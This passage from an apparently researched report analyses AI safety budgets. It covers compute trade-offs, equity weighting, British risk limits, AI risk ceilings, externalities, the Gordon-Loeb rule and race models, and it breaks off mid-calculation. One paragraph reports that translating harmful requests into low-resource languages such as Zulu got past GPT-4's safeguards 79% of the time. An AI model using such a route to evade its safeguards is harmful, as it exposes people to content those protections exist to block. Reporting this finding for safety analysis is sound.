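Impatience matters much less for budgets that count only living people. A person who faces no other danger can expect to live through about 39 of the next 40 years if the annual risk of extinction is 0.1%, and about 33 if it is 1%. A tenfold increase in risk lowers the value of survival by only about a sixth. Growiec and Prettner also make an exception for a measure that people believe will work, since it would reduce both the risk and the impatience. Warnings about extinction may therefore do more good if they come with a credible proposal.

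### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

A share of GDP is a natural budget for a country, but an AI company also has to decide which of its own activities to cut. Gan's model starts with a company that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. A regulator wants more compute for safety and can take it from either of the other two uses.

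If the compute comes from customers, they get fewer answers and less work from the AI, but no new capability is delayed. If it comes from capability research, each percentage point moved delays the end of the 18-month period by 0.11 months, or about three days. This delay gives safety work more time, so in the baseline a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces the danger 25% more than one taken from customers.

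The delay also has a cost, and its size depends on what happens once capability research is finished and no longer needs its half of the compute. If customers can use all of it, their share jumps to 95%, and every month of delay keeps that extra service from them. If the chips are poorly suited to serving customers, their share stays at 45%, and the delay costs them only the earlier arrival of better models. Gan compares how much danger each source removes per unit of service that customers lose:

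| Customers' share of compute afterwards | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

(The figures are falls in cumulative hazard, which is roughly the monthly chances of catastrophe added together.)

Taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research are equally good when customers are left with 63.5% of the compute. If customers would be left with more than that, the compute for extra safety work should come from them, and if less, some should come from capability research too. This threshold is the same whether the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75% or 25%, so people who disagree about the danger could still agree on where the compute should come from.

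But they would also have to agree on several other things. The 63.5% threshold applies when customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have had in the 18 months. If customers give up more than about 30%, capability research is the better source even if they can use all the freed compute, because they have so little left that further cuts hurt them badly. The threshold also ranges from about 43% to 240% depending on how fast the value of extra service diminishes, and if it is above 100%, capability research should always contribute.

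The best source of extra safety compute also depends on how compute is already split. If capability research uses more than 64% of it, capability research should give some up regardless of what customers can use later, because a small cut to a large programme causes little delay. Gan calculates from Anthropic's financial statements that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. That would suggest taking extra safety compute from capability research, but the 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the research share could be below 64%.

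### How far should the sacrifice go?

In Gan's scenario, the 11.5% sacrifice cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, partly because of its timing. If the company devoted a constant 14.8% of its compute to safety research, the probability would fall only to 58%. To reach 51%, it has to start with more than a third of its compute on safety research and reduce the share later, because what it learns early protects against all later risks.

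Larger sacrifices return less. The following results allow the regulator to cut capability research too, and assume that customers can use all the freed compute:

| Services customers give up | Probability of catastrophe | Fall for each further 1% of services |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | |
| 11.5% | 51% | 2.1 points |
| 34.5% | 34% | 0.7 points |
| 69.1% | 21% | 0.4 points |

Gan's regulator takes the size of the sacrifice as given, with no limit on the risk and no price on the services, so the model can't show when further sacrifice stops being worthwhile. Adding a value for lives would hardly change that. If a catastrophe killed everyone, reducing its probability by one percentage point would be worth $34 trillion for Americans alone, more than a year's US GDP. Even a 0.4-point reduction would probably be worth far more than 1% of one company's services over 18 months.

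The gap between the two models comes mainly from different assumptions about how effective safety work is. In Jones's baseline, spending a full year of national output removes a quarter of the risk. In Gan's scenario, customers of one company remove about a third of it by giving up the equivalent of two months' service. Neither figure is a measurement. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability from 75% to 40%, based on an interpretation of a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

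The scenario also assumes that the danger ends when capability research ends. In one variant where the danger continues, a constant 11.5% sacrifice leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%. A company therefore could not use the scenario to predict what its own safety budget would achieve.

### When delay costs lives

Gan counts delay as lost service, but slower progress could also lead to more deaths if advanced AI would cure diseases. In earlier work that the August 2025 slides summarise, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. If each percentage rise in income adds the same amount to well-being, they should accept up to 33%. If each percentage rise adds less as people get richer, the limit falls to 2% or below. But if AI would also halve death rates, the limit in the second case rises to about 25%, because dying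 of cancer is no better for people than dying because of AI.

Suppose that 1% of people die each year and that advanced AI would halve that rate. A one-year pause would then lead to the deaths of an extra 0.5% of the population. If the risk of extinction is 1% and the pause removes a quarter of it, the pause saves only 0.25% of the population in expectation, which is fewer people than die because of the delay. If the pause instead cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, it saves 35% in expectation, and the deaths from the delay barely affect the decision.

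Counting years of life would favour the pause more, because disease mostly kills older people, while extinction would also kill children. With a 1% risk, the pause would save more years than it loses if the average victim of extinction lost more than twice as many years as the average person AI would have cured. A 75-year-old with cancer could still reasonably object to waiting longer for a cure.

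## When does the most efficient choice treat people unfairly?

The choice that avoids the most harm in total can leave a few people in far more danger than everyone else. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two measures, which cost the same. The numbers are invented:

| | Broad measure | Targeted measure |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Each person's annual risk of death before | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 |
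| Each person's annual risk of death after | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected deaths avoided a year | 5 | 4 |

A ranking by cost-effectiveness puts the broad measure first. But the broad measure lowers each person's risk by only 1 in 200,000, while the targeted measure lowers it by 1 in 250, or 800 times as much. If the funder chooses the broad measure, each of the thousand people the targeted measure would have helped has about a 5% chance of dying from this danger within ten years.

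An equity weight, which counts harm to some people more heavily, could reverse the order. The targeted measure comes first if each death among the thousand counts for more than 1.25 deaths among the million. The order could also reverse if the funder sets a limit on the risk anyone may have to bear, regardless of what it costs to prevent. Under a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, the funder has to choose the targeted measure, because the million people are already well below the limit.

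### Total harm, priority and equal claims

Defenders of the broad measure can appeal to fairness too. If none of the 1,001,000 people knew which group they were in, all of them would want the broad measure, because it would lower their chance of dying by more. This is a good reason to start from the total, but it is less convincing as an answer to the thousand people, who do know which group they are in.

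Others would give priority to people who are worse off. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has developed a version of cost-benefit analysis that counts an improvement for more when it goes to someone whose life is going badly. But the worst off are not always the most exposed. If the thousand were well-paid test pilots and the million were poor, Adler's weights could favour the broad measure, while a weight based on exposure would favour the targeted one.

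On another view, everyone has a claim to a basic level of protection, however much good the money could do elsewhere. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which explains how Britain's Health and Safety Executive makes decisions, calls this an equity-based criterion. In practice, it often becomes a limit on the risk any individual may face.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a reason for such claims. He argues that people have a right not to have others put them at risk, and that only a fair system of risk-taking that works to their own advantage can override it. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but they all benefit from being able to drive. Even if the number of expected deaths were the same, the thousand people would have a much stronger complaint against an AI system that endangered them and gave them nothing than against one they used every day.

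HSE says that regulators who rely on limits to individual risk may plan for unrealistic worst cases and spend far more than the benefits justify. It also sees a fault in only weighing costs against benefits, which sets no upper limit on the risk one person might face.

In 1980, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that a preference for spreading risk equally conflicts with a preference for avoiding large disasters. Suppose one person has a 20% risk of dying and another has none. Giving each of them an independent 10% risk is more equal and leaves expected deaths at 0.2, but the chance that both die rises from zero to 1%. The chance that neither dies also rises, from 80% to 81%. A funder who wants both equal risks and fewer large disasters will sometimes have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

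### Weighting by income

An extra dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. McKenney, in *Updating Circular A-4*, explains that income weighting builds this into an analysis by varying the value of costs and benefits with the income of the people affected. The White House budget office's 2023 guidance on regulations gave agencies this option, as *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) notes. Its formula was:

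Weight = (median income ÷ the person's income)^1.4

A dollar therefore counts as about $2.64 if it goes to someone with half the median income and about $0.38 if it goes to someone with twice the median.

The budget office rescinded the guidance a month after it began to apply to most final rules, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Under the reinstated 2003 text, agencies should describe who gains and who loses, but the text does not provide these weights.

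One objection to weights is that people disagree about what they should be. Changing the exponent from 1.4 to 1 lowers the weight at half the median income to 2, and changing it to 2 raises the weight to 4. Weights for deaths are just as contentious. HSE says there are no generally agreed values for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person, or a death from cancer with one from a less dreaded cause.

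Economists also object that governments can help poor people more cheaply by giving them money. Suppose one measure would save a rich group $100 million, and another, at the same cost, would save a poor group $60 million. With a weight of 2, the poor group's savings would count as $120 million, so the second measure would rank higher. But if the government chose the first measure and moved $70 million from the rich group to the poor one, both groups would be better off than under the second.

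This argument is strong for financial losses if the government actually transfers the money. It is much weaker for deaths, because a transfer cannot compensate someone who has died. It also barely applies to an AI company or a foundation, because neither can tax the people who gain from its decisions.

Leaving weights out also favors some people over others, because the value of a statistical life is based on what people are willing to pay for safety, and rich people can pay more. Suppose the value is proportional to income, at $20 million for people with twice the median income and $5 million for people with half of it. Preventing three expected deaths in the rich group is then worth $60 million, while preventing ten in the poor group is worth only $50 million. With the 2023 weights, the figures become about $23 million and $132 million, so preventing the ten deaths ranks higher.

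A simpler solution is to value preventing every death equally, as the US Department of Transportation does within the United States. Global rankings need the same rule. If analysts valued preventing a death at $10 million in the United States and $1 million in a country with a tenth of the income, they would treat ten deaths there as equal to one American death. Companies that sell AI worldwide could then justify spending most of their safety budgets protecting people in rich countries.

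### Uneven protection from AI

AI safeguards have protected some groups better than others. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 refused nearly all harmful requests in English. When they translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and tried several languages for each request, they got past the safeguards 79% of the time. GPT-4 is now old, but developers still have to choose which languages to prioritise. Improving safeguards in English covers more users per dollar, while improving them in Zulu helps people who have less protection. Improving them in Zulu might also be more efficient, because attackers anywhere can use a translation tool.

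An average can hide this kind of gap. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. If a program had the higher error rate for a tenth of its users and the lower one for the rest, its overall error rate would be only 4.2%.

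Poor records can make the unfairness worse. In *CENTRY*, a proposal for continually monitoring the risk from AI systems, Banerjee and Raju (2026) note that existing databases under-represent or omit AI incidents in the Global South. If a database contains half of the incidents in one country and a quarter of those in another, a measure that works equally well in both will look twice as cost-effective in the first. Better data would fix this without an equity weight.

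### The British rule

British safety regulators combine individual limits with a comparison of costs and benefits. HSE's guidelines divide a person's annual risk of death from an activity into three regions:

| Annual risk of death | What happens |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| Between that limit and 1 in 1 million | Tolerable if those responsible keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
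| Below 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable, and regulators usually ask for nothing more |

The limit is stricter for the public because others impose the risk on them for the benefit of society. In the opening example, the targeted measure would reduce the thousand people's risk to 1 in 1,000, which is the limit for workers but ten times the limit for members of the public.

In the middle region, a company must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This rule is stricter than a cost-benefit test. In 2001, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million. A measure that cost £2.5 million and prevented one expected death would have failed a cost-benefit test, but the company would have had to pay for it if "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit.

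The courts also give cost less weight when the risk is greater, according to a judgment that HSE quotes. The multiplier therefore works like an equity weight that increases with exposure. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for hazardous industrial sites, bases individual risk on the people in greatest danger, so the company can't satisfy the rule by pointing to an average. If a measure moves risk onto other people, the added risk counts against its benefits.

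The rule's weakness is that no law defines "grossly disproportionate". Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* quotes a court that called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. In 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed requiring only measures proportionate to the risk. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), the UK Government instead promised to define the term in law and said it intended to finish by the end of the year.

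The numerical limits seldom decide a case, because the risks in most British industries are well below them. In 1999–2000, the annual risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 for construction workers and 1 in 389,000 for service workers. Public concern can also lead to stricter rules when the risk is low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licensing for companies that run adventure activities, even though few people had died doing them.

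HSE has a separate limit for disasters at major industrial sites. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A limit on each person's risk does not limit how many people could die at once. A site that exposed 100,000 people to a 1-in-100,000 risk of death would satisfy the individual limit for the public, even if the risk came from a single accident that would kill them all.

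### Limits proposed for AI

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. These are the best-known numbers in AI law, but they are not limits in this sense, because the law does not say how low a company must keep the probability of such harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) points out that the law penalises a developer only for breaking its own safety framework.

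The EU's AI Act comes closer to the view that people have claims that no total benefit can override. It bans some uses of AI because of the harm they would do to people's rights, regardless of how likely that harm is. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call this a "severity-first" approach. For example, the Act generally prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places. These claims are still not absolute, because the law makes exceptions for certain purposes.

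A risk ceiling is a proposed cap on the probability of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1% existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a company operating at this ceiling for a year would expose each person to about an 11% risk of death, more than 1,000 times the British limit for the public. Three such companies would bring the risk to 30%. The ceiling is strict only by comparison with the group's example of unrestricted development, which has a 75% chance of catastrophe. It reflects what a regulator might achieve in a very dangerous situation, and it is not defensible as a level of safety that people are entitled to.

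Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that a regulator might be unable to keep even this promise. Gan models a ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, with a deadline that allows a year's delay so that a rival does not catch up. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Without any safety research, the danger from merely operating the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling.
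2. Safety research would have to halve that danger almost six times.
3. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total.
4. Development can last at most 30 months, so if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

Meeting that minimum is not enough, because companies also need compute to develop the models. One policy devotes the first year entirely to safety research and then resumes development at its usual pace. It works only if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, and customers get no service for 30 months. If the research is as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of safety research at the start is enough, and customers lose about 4% of the value of their services over five years. All these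 figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, but a regulator that doesn't know how well safety research works still can't guarantee both a level of safety and a date.

Banerjee and Raju propose a risk budget, which divides the maximum expected harm from an AI system among its data, hardware and models. Suppose an organisation allows $4 million of expected harm from data, $2 million from hardware and $4 million from models, and the actual risks are $5 million, $1 million and $2 million. The total is within the budget, but the data risk exceeds its share, so the organisation would have to act on it. Nobody can observe these risks directly, so Banerjee and Raju's system infers them from the AI's behaviour. They acknowledge that the three parts interact and that the division is only a practical approximation.

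The budget does not address fairness between people. A system could stay within all three parts of it while one small group bore all the expected harm. Protecting that group would require a separate limit on the risk it faces.

### What counts as the event

Whether a system meets a risk limit can depend on whether the limit applies to each conversation or to a year of use. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing serious harm in each conversation, which matches the number in the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If people have a billion conversations with the system in a year, the chance of at least one serious harm that year is 63%.

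The aviation limit also applies to each kind of failure separately. An aircraft with 100 possible kinds of failure, each exactly at the limit, would have one failure every 10 million flight hours on average. A fleet of these aircraft flying 50 million hours a year would have about five failures a year.

Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which AI companies choose whichever definition makes their systems look safest. The AI Act leaves room for this because it lets companies assess some of their own systems and decide that those systems are not high-risk. A company could also avoid collecting data and then report that it had observed no harm. Regulators could remove this incentive by using the highest harm rate that is reasonably consistent with the evidence. If a company found no harm in 100 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 10,000 tests without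 harm, that limit would fall to about 0.03%, so the company would benefit from testing more.

Whether a limit applies to one incident or a yearly total matters just as much. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to an AI as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime, which is 68 times a limit of $1 billion a year. But about $50 billion of that comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud, and no single one of these comes close to the $1 billion in California's definition. The estimate relies on the researchers' assumptions and leaves out how AI helps defenders. Even so, a law that covers only huge incidents could miss most of the damage, including losses that ruin individual victims.

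A limit also has to specify whose risk it covers. In the opening example, the average risk across all 1,001,000 people is about 1 in 67,000, which is well within the British limit for the public, but a thousand of them face a risk of 1 in 200. HSE describes a real case from the late 1990s, when the average annual risk of death from gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million. Some landlords skipped safety checks and put their tenants, many of them young, in much greater danger. HSE took enforcement action despite the low average.

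A ceiling of 1% a month for each company also allows twice as much total risk if the number of companies doubles. HSE avoids a similar problem by treating everything a company controls at one site as a single activity, so the company can't meet the disaster limit by dividing up the site.

### Limits first, then cost-effectiveness

A funder can combine the two approaches by first finding the sets of measures that satisfy every limit and then choosing the one that does the most good for its cost. In mathematical terms, the funder minimises total expected harm within its budget, on the condition that no person's risk rᵢ exceeds the limit L:

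Minimise total harm, subject to total cost ≤ budget and rᵢ ≤ L for every person i

The same method works for a limit on how often disasters happen. In the invented misuse example, suppose the government requires that successful attacks happen no more than once in 50 years, or 0.02 times a year, and the funder has $100 million:

| Measures | Cost a year | Harm avoided | Successful attacks a year |
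|---|---|---|---|
| Response and safeguards | $70 million | $625 million | 0.025 |
| Safeguards and monitoring | $90 million | $600 million | 0.02 |
| Screening | $100 million | $600 million | 0.02 |

Without the limit, response and safeguards are the best choice, but they would allow an attack every 40 years, so the funder must choose safeguards and monitoring instead. The limit costs society $45 million a year, with $20 million in extra spending and $25 million in extra harm. This happens because a better response makes attacks less harmful but not rarer, so it doesn't help the funder meet a limit on frequency, though it would help meet a limit on expected harm.

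A strict limit rules out an activity if no set of measures can meet it. All four measures in the example would together leave 0.008 successful attacks a year. If each attack killed 50 people, that would be 40 times the rate that HSE considers intolerable at an industrial site. HSE warns that its figure may not suit very different dangers, but a regulator that adopted it for AI would have to keep the system off the market until someone found better protections.

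### What a badly set limit costs

A limit that is too strict can lead to more deaths by taking money from better measures. Suppose each measure in the opening example costs $20 million, so the broad one prevents a death for every $4 million. The funder buys the targeted measure, and the government then tightens the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Meeting the new limit for the thousand people would prevent another 0.9 deaths a year. If that costs $200 million, the same money could have prevented 50 deaths elsewhere, if other measures as cost-effective as the broad one were available.

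The UK government believes that its nuclear regulators have made this mistake. Their target for the public's radiation exposure from a nuclear site is 0.02 millisieverts a year, less than 1% of the 2.6 millisieverts the average person in Britain gets from all sources. By the usual estimate of cancer risk, 0.02 millisieverts corresponds to about a one-in-a-million chance of death. HSE meant that to be the level at which regulators could usually stop asking for more protection, but the government says it has led them to require expensive upgrades with no health benefit. Ministers are not neutral, because they want to build reactors quickly, but the example shows how a guideline can turn into a much stricter limit.

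Rules that protect nature can have the same problem. *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development* (Carbonez, 2026) reports that protections for fish at the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant will cost more than $926 million. One of them, a network of underwater speakers, is expected to save fewer than one salmon and between about 100 and 528 twaite shad a year. Critics argue that the money would do more for nature elsewhere.

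A limit can also move risk from many people to a few. Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail test that British planners apply to the population around a proposed reactor. The test counts people within 30 kilometres, gives more weight to those nearer the site, and excludes sites with too many people nearby. The rule is clear to developers, and an accident would harm fewer people. But the test lowers the total risk by shifting it to rural people, and someone who lives next to a reactor in the countryside is in no less danger than someone who lives next to the same reactor in a town.

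Limits that are too loose cause a different problem, because companies may treat them as targets. In Gan's simulations, a company at the limit slows development just enough to stay there. The British rule guards against this by requiring companies to keep reducing risk below the limit until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A limit for AI would need a similar requirement. Otherwise, a company could stay within the limit while ignoring cheap ways to make its systems safer.

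The risk is also harder to measure for AI than for a factory. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes capability thresholds as the more measurable option. A regulator could use a capability test to decide when a company must estimate individual risks, and then apply the limit to those estimates.

Someone still has to set the limit on risk. The UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommends that ministers, not individual regulators, define how much nuclear risk is tolerable. The 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. A process that leaves out either the people who would face the greatest risk or those who would pay for protection is likely to set the limit badly, because the first group has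 the most to lose from a loose limit and the second from a strict one.

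## What happens when the harm falls on people who are not paying?

An investor's private share is the fraction of expected harm that the investor itself would bear. In the invented misuse example, suppose the AI developer's private share is 5%, because the criminals' victims suffer almost all the damage. The developer then expects to lose only $50 million of the $1 billion a year. If it considers each measure alone, it faces these choices:

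| Measure | Cost a year | Everyone's benefit | Developer's benefit | Break-even private share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | $20 million | $250 million | $12.5 million | 8% |
| Safeguards | $50 million | $500 million | $25 million | 10% |
| Screening | $100 million | $600 million | $30 million | 16.7% |
| Monitoring | $40 million | $200 million | $10 million | 20% |

Every measure prevents total harm worth at least five times its cost, but the developer buys none of them because each would lose it money. Response, safeguards and screening together would have been worth $680 million a year to society after costs.

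A measure's break-even share is its cost divided by the total harm it avoids. This share is higher if the developer has already bought another measure. Once response and safeguards are in place, screening avoids only another $225 million in harm, so a developer would have to bear about 44% of the harm itself before it paid for all three.

The private share also tends to fall as the harm grows, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. A company worth $2 billion could bear at most 10% of the losses from a $20 billion attack and 0.02% of the losses from a $10 trillion catastrophe.

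### Two columns in every ranking

A ranking of safety investments should show the investor's benefit and everyone's benefit in separate columns. If the private share is 5% for every measure, both columns rank the measures in the same order. But the share often differs between measures. Suppose each successful attack costs the developer $4 billion in lost business, however much damage it does to the victims. Safeguards are then worth $100 million a year to the developer, twice their cost. Response has the highest ratio for society but is worth nothing to the developer, because it limits the damage without preventing any attacks.

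The two columns also help a government or foundation avoid paying for what the developer would have bought anyway. In this case, it should leave safeguards to the developer and consider paying for response.

Sometimes another company has a better reason to pay. In the misuse example, if the banks that do the screening bore 30% of the harm, screening would be worth $180 million a year to them, well above its cost. Each bank might still wait for the others to pay.

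### Whose harm should count?

Users have some influence over a developer because they can stop paying if they learn that its product is dangerous. People who don't use AI have much less influence. Someone who loses their savings to an AI-written scam email, for example, may never find out which company's model wrote it. Harm to non-users is therefore easier for a company to ignore than harm to users.

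The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for reducing those risks to AI developers and to governments and other rule-makers. Saeri and colleagues describe this mismatch as a source of misaligned incentives, although the survey did not estimate what share of the harm any company would bear.

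A government that counts only harm to its own residents also has a private share. Under the 2003 guidance that is again in force in the United States, agencies should focus on costs and benefits to American citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. If Americans bore 40% of the harm in the misuse example, a US agency following this guidance would buy response and safeguards but not screening.

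The difference is much larger for a global catastrophe, because only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. Shulman and Thornley's proposed package would prevent about 190,000 expected deaths among Americans, but at least 5 million worldwide. A government can reasonably give its taxpayers some priority when it spends their money on a danger that nobody in particular created. That priority is harder to defend when the danger comes from its own companies' products. A foundation that can spend anywhere has little reason to leave foreigners out.

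Most rankings also leave out harm to animals and AI systems. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but the study's severity scale described harm to people, and the experts found it hard to apply.

### Why a company spends less than 37% of its own loss

In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a company should spend on protecting its data. It is the best-known formula for a company that counts only its own losses:

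Net benefit = (v − S(z, v)) × L − z

- v is the probability of a breach if the company spends nothing more.
- L is what a breach would cost the company.
- z is the extra spending on security.
- S(z, v) is the probability of a breach after that spending.

Gordon and Loeb found that, for the two families of S they studied, the best budget never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the original expected loss, v × L.

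Take a developer that expects to lose $50 million a year, and suppose that each fixed sum it spends halves the loss that remains:

| Cost of each halving | Best spending | Share of the $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $5.1 million | 10% |
| $5 million | $14.0 million | 28% |
| $12.7 million | $18.4 million | 37% |
| $30 million | $6.2 million | 12% |
| $35 million | 0 | 0% |

Spending on protection is highest when its price is moderate, because a small budget removes nearly all of the loss when protection is cheap, and most of it isn't worth buying when it is expensive. For a similar reason, *Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and a colleague, 2016) notes that a company may do better to spend more on moderately vulnerable data than on its most vulnerable data.

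Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, gives a more general condition for the rule, called log-convexity. It means that each further dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. The proof is short. Let R be the expected loss that remains at the best budget, z. The last dollar avoids one dollar of loss, which is a fraction 1/R of what remains. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so the original loss was at least R × e^(z/R). Therefore:

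z ÷ original loss ≤ (z/R) × e^(−z/R) ≤ 1/e

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1/e when z equals R.

Ordinary diminishing returns do not guarantee that justified spending stays a small share of the expected loss. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* considers threats that a company can eliminate completely by spending enough. Each dollar then avoids less harm than the one before, but it can still remove a larger percentage of the remaining harm. Willemson found cases that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions and justify spending almost 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition, that the second derivative of S is continuous, raises this to almost 100%.

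The rule also fails for measures that a company can only buy whole. A $45 million system that removed a $50 million expected loss would be worth buying, although it costs 90% of that loss.

The rule can also fail when attackers respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that a company facing a rational attacker may do best to spend as much as the full potential loss, L. The best budget can also jump from zero to a very large sum after a small change in vulnerability. Gordon and Loeb's original model is static, with a fixed threat and loss. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) adapts it to attacks that come in bursts.

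### 37% of whose loss?

Gordon, Loeb and their colleagues later added outsiders' losses from a breach to their model. Under the same conditions, the best budget for society is at most 37% of private and outside losses combined. In the misuse example, this raises the maximum budget from $18.4 million to $368 million a year.

People sometimes use the rule as if it limited what society should spend, or what a company should spend to protect others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies it to the expected harm from an AI agent's actions and describes spending above 37% as over-insuring. If "expected harm" there means only the company's own loss, the limit doesn't determine how much to spend on protecting everyone else. If it means everyone's loss, the limit still depends on log-convexity, which nobody has shown to hold for AI safeguards. The 37% is also a maximum rather than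 a target, as the table shows.

A gap in spending can lead to a much larger gap in residual risk. Suppose that every $5 million halves the harm in the misuse example. A developer with a 5% private share would spend $14.0 million and leave $144 million of harm a year. The best budget for society is $35.6 million, about 2.5 times as much, which would leave $7.2 million of harm a year, one-twentieth as much.

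The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) explains weak cybersecurity the same way. Companies may invest too little even when they act rationally, because attacks on them also harm others.

### When competition makes companies invest more

Competition can increase safety investment if unsafe products cost their sellers money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, models one company that provides a language model and several that build products on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider decides how much to spend on safety and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

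Safety training lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take sales from its rivals. The agency counts those sales as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains much less, because the rivals lose them. The agencies therefore invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. In Tsoy's equations, the benefit of lower costs to one agency exceeds the benefit to the industry by a factor of:

(2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ)

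Here m is the number of agencies, and γ ranges from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With four agencies and γ at 0.5, the factor is 2. If the safety-related cost is inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, the agencies would collect about 41% more data than would maximize the industry's profit.

That is still about 6% less than the amount that maximises what Tsoy calls market welfare, which adds consumers' gains from buying the products. If there are more agencies or their products are more similar, their safety spending can exceed this amount too. But market welfare does not directly include the harm that accidents do to consumers, so spending above this amount does not show that the agencies spend too much on safety.

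One improvement to the underlying model can protect the customers of every company that uses it, but the provider may not invest if it can't recover enough of the benefit in fees. Suppose that extra safety training costs the provider $10 million and saves four agencies $4 million each. If the provider can recover only half of that $16 million in fees, it gets $8 million and does not invest. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid for the training, but each negotiates separately, and only after the provider has made its decision.

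Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks. It covers frequent, less serious errors that become rarer as developers collect more data, and that customers or regulators can trace to a seller. A catastrophe would harm many people who never bought the product, and customers would not have a series of smaller accidents to learn from. The result is a good reason to expect competition to reduce rude or inaccurate answers, but not to prevent a pandemic.

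### When companies race

Competition is more likely to reduce safety if the first company to build a very powerful AI would win a large prize. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if that team wins. A team's progress is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the most progress wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e, for enmity, measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

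Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team could overtake by lowering its safety to just below s − Δ. It has no reason to do so if losing to the leader is at least as good:

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, so s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore can't safely choose a level above Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 20%, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 40%.

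Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Information about rivals also increases the danger, so making companies' capabilities public would not necessarily make a race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model and shows that each team's expected payoff rises in proportion to the average level of safety, so all the teams would benefit if they were all more careful.

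Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

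A company might do this because staying out would not protect it. Take two companies and an invented AGI that has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, which each company values at −20, and otherwise gives the winner a prize of 10. If one company is going to build it anyway, the other can expect:

Stay out: 0.6 × (−20) = −12  
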